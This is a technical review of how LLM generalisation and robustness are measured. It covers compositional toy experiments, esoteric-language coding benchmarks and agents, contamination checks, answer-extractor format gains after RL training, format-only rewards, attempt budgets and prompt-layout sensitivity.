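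The models also learned the missing combination quickly when about 15 in every 100,000 fine-tuning examples came from it. Such a small number of examples can hardly have taught them the answer for each string separately, so they probably already had most of what they needed. Zhao and colleagues see this kind of fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar data.

Scoring only the final answer would have hidden one of the failures. A model trained on F1 F2 and tested on F2 F1 got 100% of the answers right but none of the intermediate steps, because it still applied F1 first and the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. Zhao and colleagues then added F3, which reverses the string. The order of F2 and F3 does affect the result, and models trained on one order got both the steps and the answers wrong on the other.

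Even the 0.01% score on recombined operations seems to be a coincidence, because the wrong operation gives the right answer for some strings, such as ANAN. This is true of only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or about 0.006%.

### Longer strings, more steps and damaged prompts

For the length test, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on four-letter strings only. It scored 100% on four letters and 0% on two, three, five and six. Given the five-letter string IGLLQ with F1 F2, it answered TYYV, one letter short of the correct TYYDV. Exact matching counts all these failures equally, but BLEU, which gives partial credit for shared runs of symbols, was 0.42 at two letters, 0.55 at three, 0.62 at five and 0.48 at six, so the output got worse as the length moved further from four. Padding the training strings with blanks didn't help, but packing the training text into groups did, because the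 model then saw a range of lengths.

Changing the number of steps gave the same pattern. Two larger models, fine-tuned on two-step problems, scored 100% on two steps and 0% on one. On three steps, one scored 0% and the other 0.26%. The one-step result is more damaging, because anyone who can do F1 and then F2 should be able to do F1 alone. When a small model trained on F1 F1 was asked to apply F1 once to AABD, it wrote some extra letters and answered AABD, which is the result of applying F1 twice.

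In the format test, the experimenters inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the prompt at random. With 5% noise, the fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B fell from 100% to 32.3% and Qwen3-14B to 10.0%. With 30% noise, they scored 1.1% and 0.2%. Prompt robustness, in the sense used here, requires the task to stay the same, and much of this noise changed the task. Deleting a letter from APPL leaves APL, which is a different problem, and replacing a letter with an unknown symbol leaves no clear answer. Noise outside the string and the operations lowered scores less.

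### What the error bound allows

Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

R_test is the expected loss on test problems, R_train is the average loss on the n training examples, and B is the largest possible loss. Δ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of problems.

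The formula gives an upper bound that grows with Δ, but the loss itself need not grow. If no test problem occurs in training, Δ takes its maximum value of 1 and the bound is at least 2B, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed B. This happens with F1 F1 after training on the other pairs, and with five-digit sums after training on three-digit ones, even though a model that has learned column addition gets those sums right. The argument for the mirage therefore depends on the experiments.

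### Whether toy models say anything about large ones

One objection is that these models were trained only on letter strings. A large language model is trained on text that combines words, steps and ideas in many different ways, and may have learned from it that parts can be combined freely.

Zhao and colleagues reply that they trained models of two architectures, with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, and found the same failures in all of them. They also fine-tuned the ordinarily pretrained models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the letter problems. On recombined operations, LLaMA scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%, and both scored zero after training on a single pair.

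This shows that size and pretraining don't prevent the failure, but the training was still narrow. The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about three million examples in one rigid format. Before fine-tuning, the models answered at random because the label F1 meant nothing to them, and nobody explained it in words, as a user would. So the experiment is good evidence about narrow fine-tuning but weaker evidence about a general model given an explanation of a new task. Zhao and colleagues accept that natural language is richer than their strings and that the failures may look different there.

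Small models don't always fail at greater lengths either. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 40 digits, and the best of them could add 100-digit numbers when the notation marked each digit's place.

An earlier benchmark, Scylla, tried to measure the same gap in large models. Qi, Luo and colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025), where they tested 28 models on 20 tasks at five levels of complexity, with familiar and unfamiliar data for each task. The gap between scores on the two kinds of data first widened as tasks became more complex and then narrowed again. They called the level with the widest gap the critical complexity, and found that it was higher for larger models. Those models are now old, so the exact levels matter little, but the shape of the curve is still a useful warning. Like the near-far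 gap, this one should be read alongside the scores, since a model that fails both sets has a gap of zero.

### Programming in languages few people use

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests commercial models on 80 programming problems in five esoteric languages, which their inventors designed as curiosities or jokes. The problems are divided into four tiers of 20 and range from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program must pass six tests to count as correct. One of the researchers solved most of the problems using the same documentation that the models received, so the tasks are possible.

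To measure rarity, they counted the GitHub repositories tagged with each language in May 2026. Python had 684,596. Brainfuck, whose programs use eight one-character commands to move along a row of memory cells, had 2,028. Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, had 125. Befunge-98, whose programs run in any direction across a grid, had 86. Unlambda, built entirely from functions applied to functions, had 25, and Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays, had 11.

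Adding two integers takes one line in Python but much more work in Brainfuck. A Brainfuck program reads the character "5" as the number 53, has to handle minus signs itself, and works with cells that hold only 0 to 255. One of the tests is 999 + 1, so the program must spread each number over several cells and carry between them.

The Python versions of the 80 problems are the control. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all of them, and Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 solved 79 each. The table shows each model's best percentage in the esoteric languages across five prompting methods, none of which gave the model tools of its own.

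| Model | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Unlambda | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 6.2 | 11.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| o4-mini | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.0 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

Every success was in the easiest tier. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by 0.8 points on average, which was not statistically significant. Allowing eight attempts per problem instead of one raised GPT-5.4's score on Befunge-98 only from 5.0% to 8.8%. The best results came from running the program and returning the outcome to the model for up to five rounds of correction. That feedback included the inputs and expected outputs of all six tests, so these scores are, if anything, too high.

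In March 2026, Sharma and Chopra presented the results on their project page as evidence that models write code from memorised training data and do not really reason about programs. They also reported a first result for agents, systems in which a model can run programs and edit files, with OpenAI's Codex agent scoring 13.8% on Brainfuck. The revised paper makes the narrower claim that skill in familiar languages transfers poorly to unfamiliar ones.

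### The same problems with tools

By June the results had changed. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The agents could run their programs on their own inputs as often as they liked. They had three submissions per problem and learned only whether the hidden tests passed.

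| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

GPT-5.4 went from solving almost none of the problems to solving almost all of them, while Kimi K2.5 improved substantially only on Whitespace. Across two repeat sessions, scores changed by at most two problems out of 80. The six agents' average scores were up to 88.4 points apart, although the same agents had scored within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real Python projects.

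The strongest agents solved the problems mostly by avoiding the unfamiliar language. To add two integers, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that tracked the memory cells by name and generated the Brainfuck code, a method Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. The resulting 24,500-character Brainfuck program passed, and Opus reused the Python code on later problems.

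These results are from June 2026, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. The benchmark can no longer measure much improvement in the best agents, at least in these four languages.

### Weak reasoning or unfamiliar syntax

The Python scores show that the models knew the algorithms, which rules out the simplest version of the weak-reasoning explanation. Unfamiliar syntax explains some of the failures. In Sharma and Chopra's revised analysis, 70 to 100% of GPT-5.4's attempts in Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare broke the rules of the language and never ran. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most programs were valid, and the most common fault was a wrong result. The March page gave a rather different breakdown, in which 93.4% of Befunge-98 failures were crashes or endless loops, so the exact shares deserve little weight.

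The oddest result was in Whitespace, where all five models scored zero. The three solved examples in the few-shot prompt are also among the 80 test problems, so a model could have scored 3.8% by copying them. Unless the experimenters excluded those three problems from the count, the difficulty was in producing a page of invisible characters at all. With tools, every agent scored at least as high in Whitespace as in any other language tested.

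Rarity alone doesn't explain the scores either. Whitespace has more tagged repositories than Befunge-98, yet without tools the models did far better on Befunge-98. Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty can't be the main cause, because AI systems have solved olympiad and open problems in mathematics. But a hard proof doesn't require tracking dozens of memory cells through thousands of characters without error. Sharma and Chopra accept that settling the question would take an invented language of matched difficulty, with a controlled amount of it in the training data.

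The agents provide a partial test, because Sharma and colleagues also ran them without metaprogramming. GPT-5.4 solved 5 of the 80 Brainfuck problems without tools, 29 as an agent that had to write Brainfuck directly, and 79 as an agent that could generate it with Python. With JavaScript and Rust generators, it solved 77 and 79. So practice with an interpreter helped, but most of the gain came from moving the bookkeeping into a language where the model could name things. To enforce the ban on metaprogramming, the experimenters also removed the agent's command line, which may account for some of the difference. The agents also had different documentation from the earlier models. For example, their documentation calls "You are 72" invalid in the Shakespeare language, but the original paper prints a sample program containing that line.

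Telling weaker agents about the strategy helped them little. With written advice to build a generator, Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8. When they also received a small library of working Python helpers, with no solutions in it, they reached 64 and 53. Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently combine the helpers but couldn't build them. This is a kind of reasoning weakness, but a more specific one than being unable to program outside Python.

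Whether GPT-5.4 "generalises to Brainfuck" therefore depends on whether the claim is about the model or the agent. The agent solves new problems in this rare language, but it does so by turning them into Python problems.

### Contamination and what the checks rule out

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in the training data. A model can then pass a test of supposedly new problems through memorisation. The usual filter removes training documents that share exact text, such as a long run of words, with a test question.

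Such a filter misses any copy that has been reworded. "Read two integers and output their sum" and "Given a pair of whole numbers, print the total" have no two consecutive words in common. The maze and railway problems in *The Generalization Spectrum* share a solution but little wording, and even the search by text similarity, which is more forgiving than exact matching, missed more than half of such pairs. A language model given all the originals found them, but comparing a whole pretraining corpus with every test question in this way would take a great deal of computation. If the developer keeps the data secret, nobody outside can run any filter on it.

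A model can't have seen the text of a problem written after its training ended, so there is no need to search the training data for it. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a new set of school arithmetic problems in the style of the widely used GSM8k. Sharma and Chopra recount that some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k. A gap like this suggests contamination, provided the two sets are equally hard. But a new problem can still have an old solution, as the railway problem would if someone wrote it tomorrow. Problems also stop being new as later models are trained. Version 6 of LiveCodeBench, which collects dated contest problems, stops at April 2025, so a model trained this year may have seen all of it.

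Rewriting an old problem tests whether a model's memory of it depends on the wording. The supervised model in *The Generalization Spectrum* failed this test, losing its gains when the story changed. But a model that remembers the method for solving the original will still pass. A lower score may also mean only that the new version is harder or ambiguous.

A rare programming language can still test generalisation when the model already knows the problem and its solution, as long as it has not seen the solution in that language. Sharma and Chopra argue that developers have no commercial reason to train on Brainfuck. That argument is less convincing now that the benchmark exists, because its problems and tests are public and an interpreter can automatically score any number of practice programs for reinforcement learning. Sharma and Chopra also expect the language's rarity to protect the test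 less over time. They planned to add at least 40 private problems in November 2026 and more every six months.

The models behind the June results, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are unlikely to have trained on the benchmark's answers, because they came out in February and on 5 March 2026, around the time the benchmark first appeared. Their training data may still have included plenty of other Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues therefore claim only that the languages were much rarer than ordinary ones in public code, not that they were outside the training distribution. Only an experimenter who trains the model, as Zhao and colleagues did, can say that a given combination was absent from its training data.

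## Checking that the score measures answers and not answer format

A computer can check a contest program by running it, but on most other benchmarks the score depends on an answer extractor, which finds the answer in the model's output. If training changes where a model writes its answers, the score can rise even though the answers stay the same.

### One answer, two scores

Lyu's example compares Qwen2.5-7B with a model that the SimpleRL-Zoo project trained from it using RL. Both models chose the same correct option, but only the RL model got credit, because it put the letter in a box.

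The question belongs to ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. On 500 of them, the RL model scored 30.6 points higher than the base model with the box-only extractor. Lyu then scored the same outputs with a *fixed extractor*, which applies the same rules to both models and accepts an answer in a box or in the text. With this extractor, the RL model's lead fell to 9.8 points.

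Write acc(M, e) for the accuracy of model M according to extractor e, with h for an extractor from public code and ω for the fixed one. Then

reported gain = acc(RL, h) − acc(base, h)

fixed gain = acc(RL, ω) − acc(base, ω)

format gain = reported gain − fixed gain

format share = format gain / reported gain

Here the format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, and the format share is 20.8 / 30.6, or 68%.

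Even the 9.8-point gain is probably an overestimate. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 responses and in 7 of the RL model's, and counted them all as wrong. In 43 of the 56, another extractor found the correct answer in a form that the fixed one does not accept, usually an option written out in full on its own line. Counting those 43 as correct raises the base model's accuracy from 78.4% to 87.0% and removes almost all of the gain.

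### Where different extractors look

Four public extractors can read multiple-choice answers. Lyu ran all of them on the same 1,000 responses.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain from RL (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | the last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | the last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | a box, then phrases such as "the answer is" | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | a box first, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
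| simple-evals | a line of the form "Answer: B" | −1.8 |

The last extractor searches for a line that the model is told to write in the extractor's own prompt but not in Lyu's prompts. It gave the RL model exactly 0% in more than half of the comparisons on tests of this kind where Lyu could check the extractor.

Small details of the code also matter. The evaluation loop in the Qwen2.5-Math repository searches the response for a letter, outside the function that extracts answers. Someone who copied only the function would find a gain of 12.8 points instead of 1.0. The Open-Reasoner-Zero function returns the whole response if it finds no box. Lyu compared only the first character with the key, so an unboxed response that began with "Answer" counted as a choice of option A.

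RL teaches a model to box its answers because the reward also comes from an extractor. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, recommends a strict extractor that gives credit only for boxed answers. A looser one might reward a stray number that was never meant as the answer. The guide also warns that an extractor which rejects "1/2" when the key has "0.5" trains the model to write answers in the form the extractor accepts. A strict rule is sensible during training because the model can learn it. But if the experimenter applies the same rule to the base model, that model loses marks for not following a convention it never learned.

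A lenient extractor can make the opposite error and credit a model with an answer it never gave. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a test in which models judge claims true or false. When a response had no clear verdict, the original extractor took the last "true" or "false" anywhere in the text. Under this rule the base model scored 0.86 and the best RL model 0.69, so RL seemed to do harm. Under a strict rule the base model scored 0.27 and the RL model 0.65. The base model often ran out of space before reaching a verdict, and the lenient rule had taken a "true" or "false" from its unfinished reasoning as its answer.

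### The pooled result

Lyu studied seven pairs of models. In each pair, the developers had trained the second model from the first by RL, with no supervised fine-tuning in between. Every model answered up to 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks under two prompts, and Lyu scored the responses with nine extractors from six public repositories. Lyu made 616 comparisons, each for one pair on one benchmark with one prompt and one extractor.

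The main result covers ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, all multiple-choice tests outside the domain of the RL training. Developers often take gains on such tests as evidence that skill learned in mathematics has transferred. Lyu kept a comparison only if the reported gain was clearly positive, the fixed extractor found answers in at least half of each model's responses, and the two models' extraction rates were no more than 20 percentage points apart. This left 46 comparisons from four pairs of models, all with about 7 billion weights.

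The reported gains in the 46 comparisons total 1,032.8 points, of which 849.2 are format gain. The pooled format share is 82% (95% interval 77% to 87%). Removing the format gain lowers the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0. Lyu added up the points before dividing so that a comparison with a tiny reported gain could not dominate the average.

The difference comes from where the models put their answers. Among the responses to these tests that the fixed extractor could read, 27% of the base models' and 58% of the RL models' contained a box. On free-form mathematics problems, both kinds of model boxed at least 96% of their answers, and the format gain under the box-only extractors was close to zero. So a developer who checked the extractor on mathematics would find nothing wrong, but could still get an inflated result on the tests of transfer. Lyu had too few usable comparisons elsewhere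 to tell whether the change of domain or the multiple-choice form caused this.

The rule for choosing comparisons favours a high share, because a large format gain makes a clearly positive reported gain more likely. When Lyu pooled every comparison with a nonzero reported gain, the share fell to 75%. Over all 100 comparisons that the fixed extractor could read, the average reported gain was only 7.5 points and the average fixed gain was 1.6. The 46 comparisons are also far from independent. The two box-only extractors, which follow the same algorithm, account for 89% of the reported gain, and the three Qwen pairs account for almost all of it.

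### Independent readers and different prompts

Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules might have produced the result. To check this, two language models read 2,720 of the responses and recorded the option each response gave, and a third model settled disagreements. They did not see the answer key or the name of the model that wrote the response. When the fixed extractor had found a letter, they found the same one 98.6% of the time. When their readings replaced the extractor's, the format share was 77% (interval 70% to 85%).

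Their figure is lower because of the responses in which the fixed extractor found no answer. The readers found a correct answer in 52% of the RL models' responses of this kind and 39% of the base models', so they credited RL with slightly more real improvement. The sample is too small to show whether 77% and 82% differ. On the ARC-Challenge example, the readers judged both models right on 90% of 80 sampled questions, which suggests no real gain. Lyu prepared 120 responses for people to check, but nobody has read them yet.

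The format share was 79% when the prompt asked for the letter in a box and 86% when it did not. The request led base models to box more of their answers, though still fewer than the RL models did.

In a pilot with another form of the request, the share for one pair on MMLU was only 31%. The base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its responses, compared with 24% for the RL model. When they did give one, their accuracy was about the same, 55.8% for the base model and 56.7% for the RL model. The RL model had mostly learned to give a readable answer more often. Lyu's measure does not count this as format gain. Users would surely notice the improvement, but it is little evidence that the model understands the subjects better.

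### How far the 82% extends

Lyu chose which extractors to use on which benchmarks. Nearly all of the reported gain comes from extractors that look for a boxed answer first. The repositories these extractors come from do not use them that way on these tests. For the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also reads letters in the text, the share was 56%.

Lyu also did not reproduce any published score. SimpleRL-Zoo reported that RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MMLU by 18.6 points. The other two rows come from Lyu's outputs for the same two models, using the prompt with the instruction to box the answer.

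| Accuracy on MMLU (%) | Base model | RL model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by the developers | 38.0 | 56.6 | 18.6 |
| Lyu's outputs, fixed extractor | 53.6 | 57.4 | 3.8 |
| Lyu's outputs, box-only extractor | 24.0 | 55.8 | 31.8 |

The RL model's three figures are within two points of each other, while the base model's differ by almost 30. The developers used a different prompt and sampled answers at random, so this table can't show how much of their 18.6 points is due to format. It does suggest that the base model's score needs closer checking than the RL model's. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the base-model scores in seven RL papers with official ones and found most of the papers' scores too low, partly because of answer format and parsing.

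The result was very different for a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a model trained from it with an RL recipe called DAPO. The format share was 2%, with an interval from −19% to 20%. The base model boxed 99% of its answers when told to, and the RL model boxed only 15% without that instruction, so there was little difference in format to inflate the score. Lyu had said before running this test that a share below 40% would limit the main result to models of 7 billion weights or fewer. We can't tell from one pair whether size, the recipe or the base model caused the difference.

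The fixed extractor can also fail. In a pilot with a Llama model and 100 questions, RL moved answers out of the places the extractor checks. The extractor found answers in 80 of the base model's responses but only 53 of the RL model's, and the RL model scored 19 points lower. Among responses with an extracted answer, the RL model was right slightly more often than the base model.

### Training on format alone

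Several groups have rewarded a model for the format of its answers without checking whether the answers were correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any response that contained a boxed expression. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 points when the reward was for correct answers.

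Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for giving answers in a valid mathematical format, whether or not they were correct. For about the first 15 steps, the model improved as fast as it did with a reward for correctness, and roughly 85% of the total improvement came in those steps. Then the format-only run levelled off. The researchers repeated the experiment with other models.

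| Score on MATH-500 (%) | Before RL | Format reward | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.4 | 63.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8 | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra mathematics training | 31.0 | 59.0 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 1.0 | 27.4 | 22.4 |
| Mathstral-7B | 51.4 | 52.0 | 61.8 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format reward recovered 21.8 of 23.8 points, or 92%. Shao and colleagues found 47% for the same model on the same test. They defined the format reward differently, which may explain some of the gap. For Mathstral, the format reward recovered only 6%. These percentages depend on the model and the set-up, so a developer can't use one model's percentage to correct another model's score.

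They are not format shares in Lyu's sense either. Rewarding format can increase the number of correct answers as well as the number of boxed ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a format reward and raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 65.0%. A correctness reward raised it to 73.6%. With the format reward, the share of responses containing a box rose from 60% to 94%, which looks like only a change of format.

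But in a related run, where they rewarded correct answers to a single problem, they also had a language model judge the responses regardless of whether the answers were boxed. Judged this way, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 74.6%, almost exactly the rise the ordinary extractor showed. So in that run the model did get more answers right. They point out that the base model repeated itself at the end of about 40% of its responses and so might never reach a final result. Training that stops this repetition would raise the number of correct answers without teaching the model any mathematics.

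Shao and colleagues' results also show that a gain from a format reward need not come from better formatting. When they gave rewards at random, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points, more than with the format reward. The model often reasons by writing Python code, which it cannot run, and it did so more often after training. It was right on 61% of the problems where it wrote code and 28% of the others. Most models outside the Qwen family gained little or nothing from such rewards.

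Tracking a strict and a lenient score side by side during training gives a better picture of whether the answers are improving or only their format. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked both scores for a model with 1.5 billion weights. The strict score required the trained answer format, and the lenient score ignored it. A short RL run raised the strict score from 0.050 to 0.175, while the lenient score changed much less. After 2,000 more training steps, the lenient score had also risen, from 0.300 to 0.408, and the strict score had caught up. Once the two scores are equal, better formatting can't raise the strict score any further, so any later rise must come from better answers.

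Human judgements support the same conclusion. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026), Chang, Zhang and Wu found that strict scores rose more than the number of correct answers that people found in a sample of 625 responses. In two sets of results, 93% and 84% of the strict gain came from the narrowing gap between the strict and lenient scores. The lenient scores also rose, by between 2 and 8 points.

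### Unequal budgets and unanswered questions

Even with a fair extractor, a comparison can go wrong if the models get different numbers of attempts. In their position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to reports that count an RL model as successful if any of several attempts is right, but give the base model fewer attempts. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, its chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, so extra attempts can raise the score without any improvement in the model.

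A re-test of several published models used one common set-up and averaged 32 attempts per problem. On the AIME 2024 competition, the small model Open-RS3 fell from its published score of 46.7% to 30.9%, while DAPO rose slightly, from 50.0% to 51.6%. The published scores came from various prompts, sampling settings and ways of averaging, so the differences show how much the set-up matters but not which part of it caused them. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 percentage points.

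Training can also raise a model's score by making it answer questions it used to leave blank. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 four-option questions, gets 20 right and declines the rest. If training only teaches it to guess, it will get about 15 of the other 60 right by chance, and its score will rise from 20% to 35%. Tu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing accuracy on the questions that both models attempted. On a factual test, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no extractable answer to 2,492 questions, while a version with RL training left only 63 unanswered. On the questions both attempted, the original model's accuracy was 17.4% and the RL version's was 17.1%. SFT can also reduce blanks, as a version trained by SFT on another model's reasoning left only 76 questions unanswered. Accuracy can also improve when a model leaves fewer blanks. DeepSeek-R1 left fewer than DeepSeek-V3 and was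 more accurate on the questions both attempted, 34.6% to 27.5%.

A question is "unattempted" here if the extractor finds no answer in the response, so the count also depends on the extractor. If a model puts its answer in an unexpected place, it will seem to have declined to answer.

Tu and colleagues also tested for contamination by showing models only the first 80% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered 58% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, but none from AIME 2025, which was released after the model. Much of the evidence on format rewards comes from testing Qwen models on MATH-500, so some of the ability those rewards bring out may be memory of the test.

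### Re-scoring a claimed gain

A developer can check a reported gain without training anything again.

1. Store every response from both models, along with the prompt, the token limit, the sampling settings and the number of attempts. These should be the same for both models. Lyu did all the scoring on a laptop, since only generating the responses needs a graphics processor.

2. Score the stored responses twice, once with the benchmark's usual extractor and once with one that accepts any clearly stated answer from either model. Name both extractors and publish both gains. The difference between them is the format gain.

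3. Report how often each extractor found an answer, separately for each model. This limits how wrong the score can be. In the ARC-Challenge example, the fixed extractor found nothing in 11.2% of the base model's responses and 1.4% of the RL model's. If all the missed base-model answers were right and all the missed RL answers wrong, the gain of 9.8 points would become a loss of 1.4. In the opposite case it would be 11.2. A gain smaller than the share of unread responses is not yet established.

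4. Read a sample by hand, using the same questions for both models and hiding which model wrote each response. Include responses in which the extractor found an answer, because it may have picked up the wrong one. If it misread 10 of 100 sampled responses from one model, the true rate for that model is probably between about 4% and 16%. When the claimed gain is only a few points, a sample of that size is too small to confirm it.

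## Varying the wording and layout of the prompt

Re-scoring stored answers can show that a gain is more than format gain, but those answers all come from one version of the prompt. To test prompt robustness, an experimenter asks the same questions using several versions of the prompt and checks whether the answers stay equally correct. The test works only if all the versions set the same task and the scoring method does not favour any of them.

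### Choosing changes that keep the task

Layout is the easiest part of a prompt to change without changing its meaning. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents a grammar that generates equivalent layouts. Each field of a prompt has a label, a separator and the text itself, as in "Passage: ..." followed by "Answer: ...". The grammar can capitalise the label, swap the colon for another separator, put the fields on separate lines or number the options with Roman numerals. It doesn't change the wording, so nobody has to check that each version still means the same thing. If the options are relabelled, the instruction must use the new labels too.

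Rewording needs more care because it can change the task. "Give me the total of 412 and 365" keeps the task, but "Roughly what do 412 and 365 make?" changes it, because 780 is now a good answer. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, started from a public collection of human-written templates, which are the fixed text around each question, and kept those that fit the current version of their dataset, preserved the type of task and could be solved from the prompt alone. The second criterion ruled out a template that turned a sentence-completion test into a test of naming topics. The third ruled out one that asked "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and expected the answer "other location", a label that the prompt never mentions. Every model fails on such a template, so including it would make every model look sensitive to wording.

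Real users also make typing errors, so some experimenters add similar errors to their prompts. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a change if the right answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions with typos, deleted small words, or split or merged words, and it found only five that failed this test. For example, splitting "greater than" could change the logic of a question, and deleting "of" could make a quantity ambiguous.

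Three experts also labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs in 94% of cases. Since GPT-5 flagged almost nothing in the larger sample, most of the other 6% were probably questions that the experts labelled as damaged and GPT-5 did not. If so, damaged questions could account for much of a four- or five-point drop. A stricter check would have people answer the changed questions without seeing the originals, because someone who has just read the original can easily overlook a missing word.

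### Differences of up to 76 points from layout

Sclar and colleagues tested models from 2023 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with solved examples in the prompt. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 points between equivalent layouts of the same task. With ten random layouts per task, the median gap between the best and worst was 7.5 points. Larger models, more examples and instruction training did not remove the gap.

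A layout that suited one model did not reliably suit another, so the choice of layout could change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other model led by at least two points under a different layout about 14% of the time.

These results come from comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the allowed answers. The gaps were even larger when the beginning of the model's text was compared with the answer key instead, so the size of the effect depended partly on the scoring method.

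### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, varying the wording of the instruction, the labels of the options and the way the template asked for the answer. They then compared two scoring methods. Heuristic scoring followed fixed rules, which for multiple-choice questions meant taking the option with the highest probability. The other method used an *LLM judge*, a second language model that compares each response with the correct answer to check whether they match.

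On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2, an open model with 9 billion weights, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under heuristic scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The order of the models also became more stable. The rank correlation between two templates is 1 when they put the models in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The table gives the average correlation over all pairs of templates for the four open models. For the last column, human raters marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

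| Benchmark | Rank correlation, heuristic scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

The improvement was largest on ARC-Challenge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the order of the models still changed a good deal under the judge. Good rules can be as stable as a judge. On MATH, where the rule-based scorer recognises equivalent expressions, both methods had correlations of 0.96.

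The multiple-choice comparison also changes both how the model answers and how the answer is scored. The heuristic method uses only the model's probabilities for the options, while the judge reads a written answer. The fall from 0.28 to 0.005 may therefore come partly from letting the model write its answer. Lyu, by contrast, scored the same stored text twice, so any difference there came from the extractor.

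Over all six benchmarks, the human raters found that the 12 templates agreed on 73% of questions. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have minimal effect on correctness. But it also means that the result depended on the template for more than a quarter of the questions. A tiny standard deviation is compatible with this, because opposite changes cancel out in an average. Suppose 14% of 1,000 questions are unstable, as on ARC-Challenge, and each of these is right under half of the templates, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the accuracy is then

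√(0.14 × 0.25 / 1000) ≈ 0.006

which is about what they measured for Gemma-2. So they have good evidence that average scores are stable, but much weaker evidence that individual answers are.

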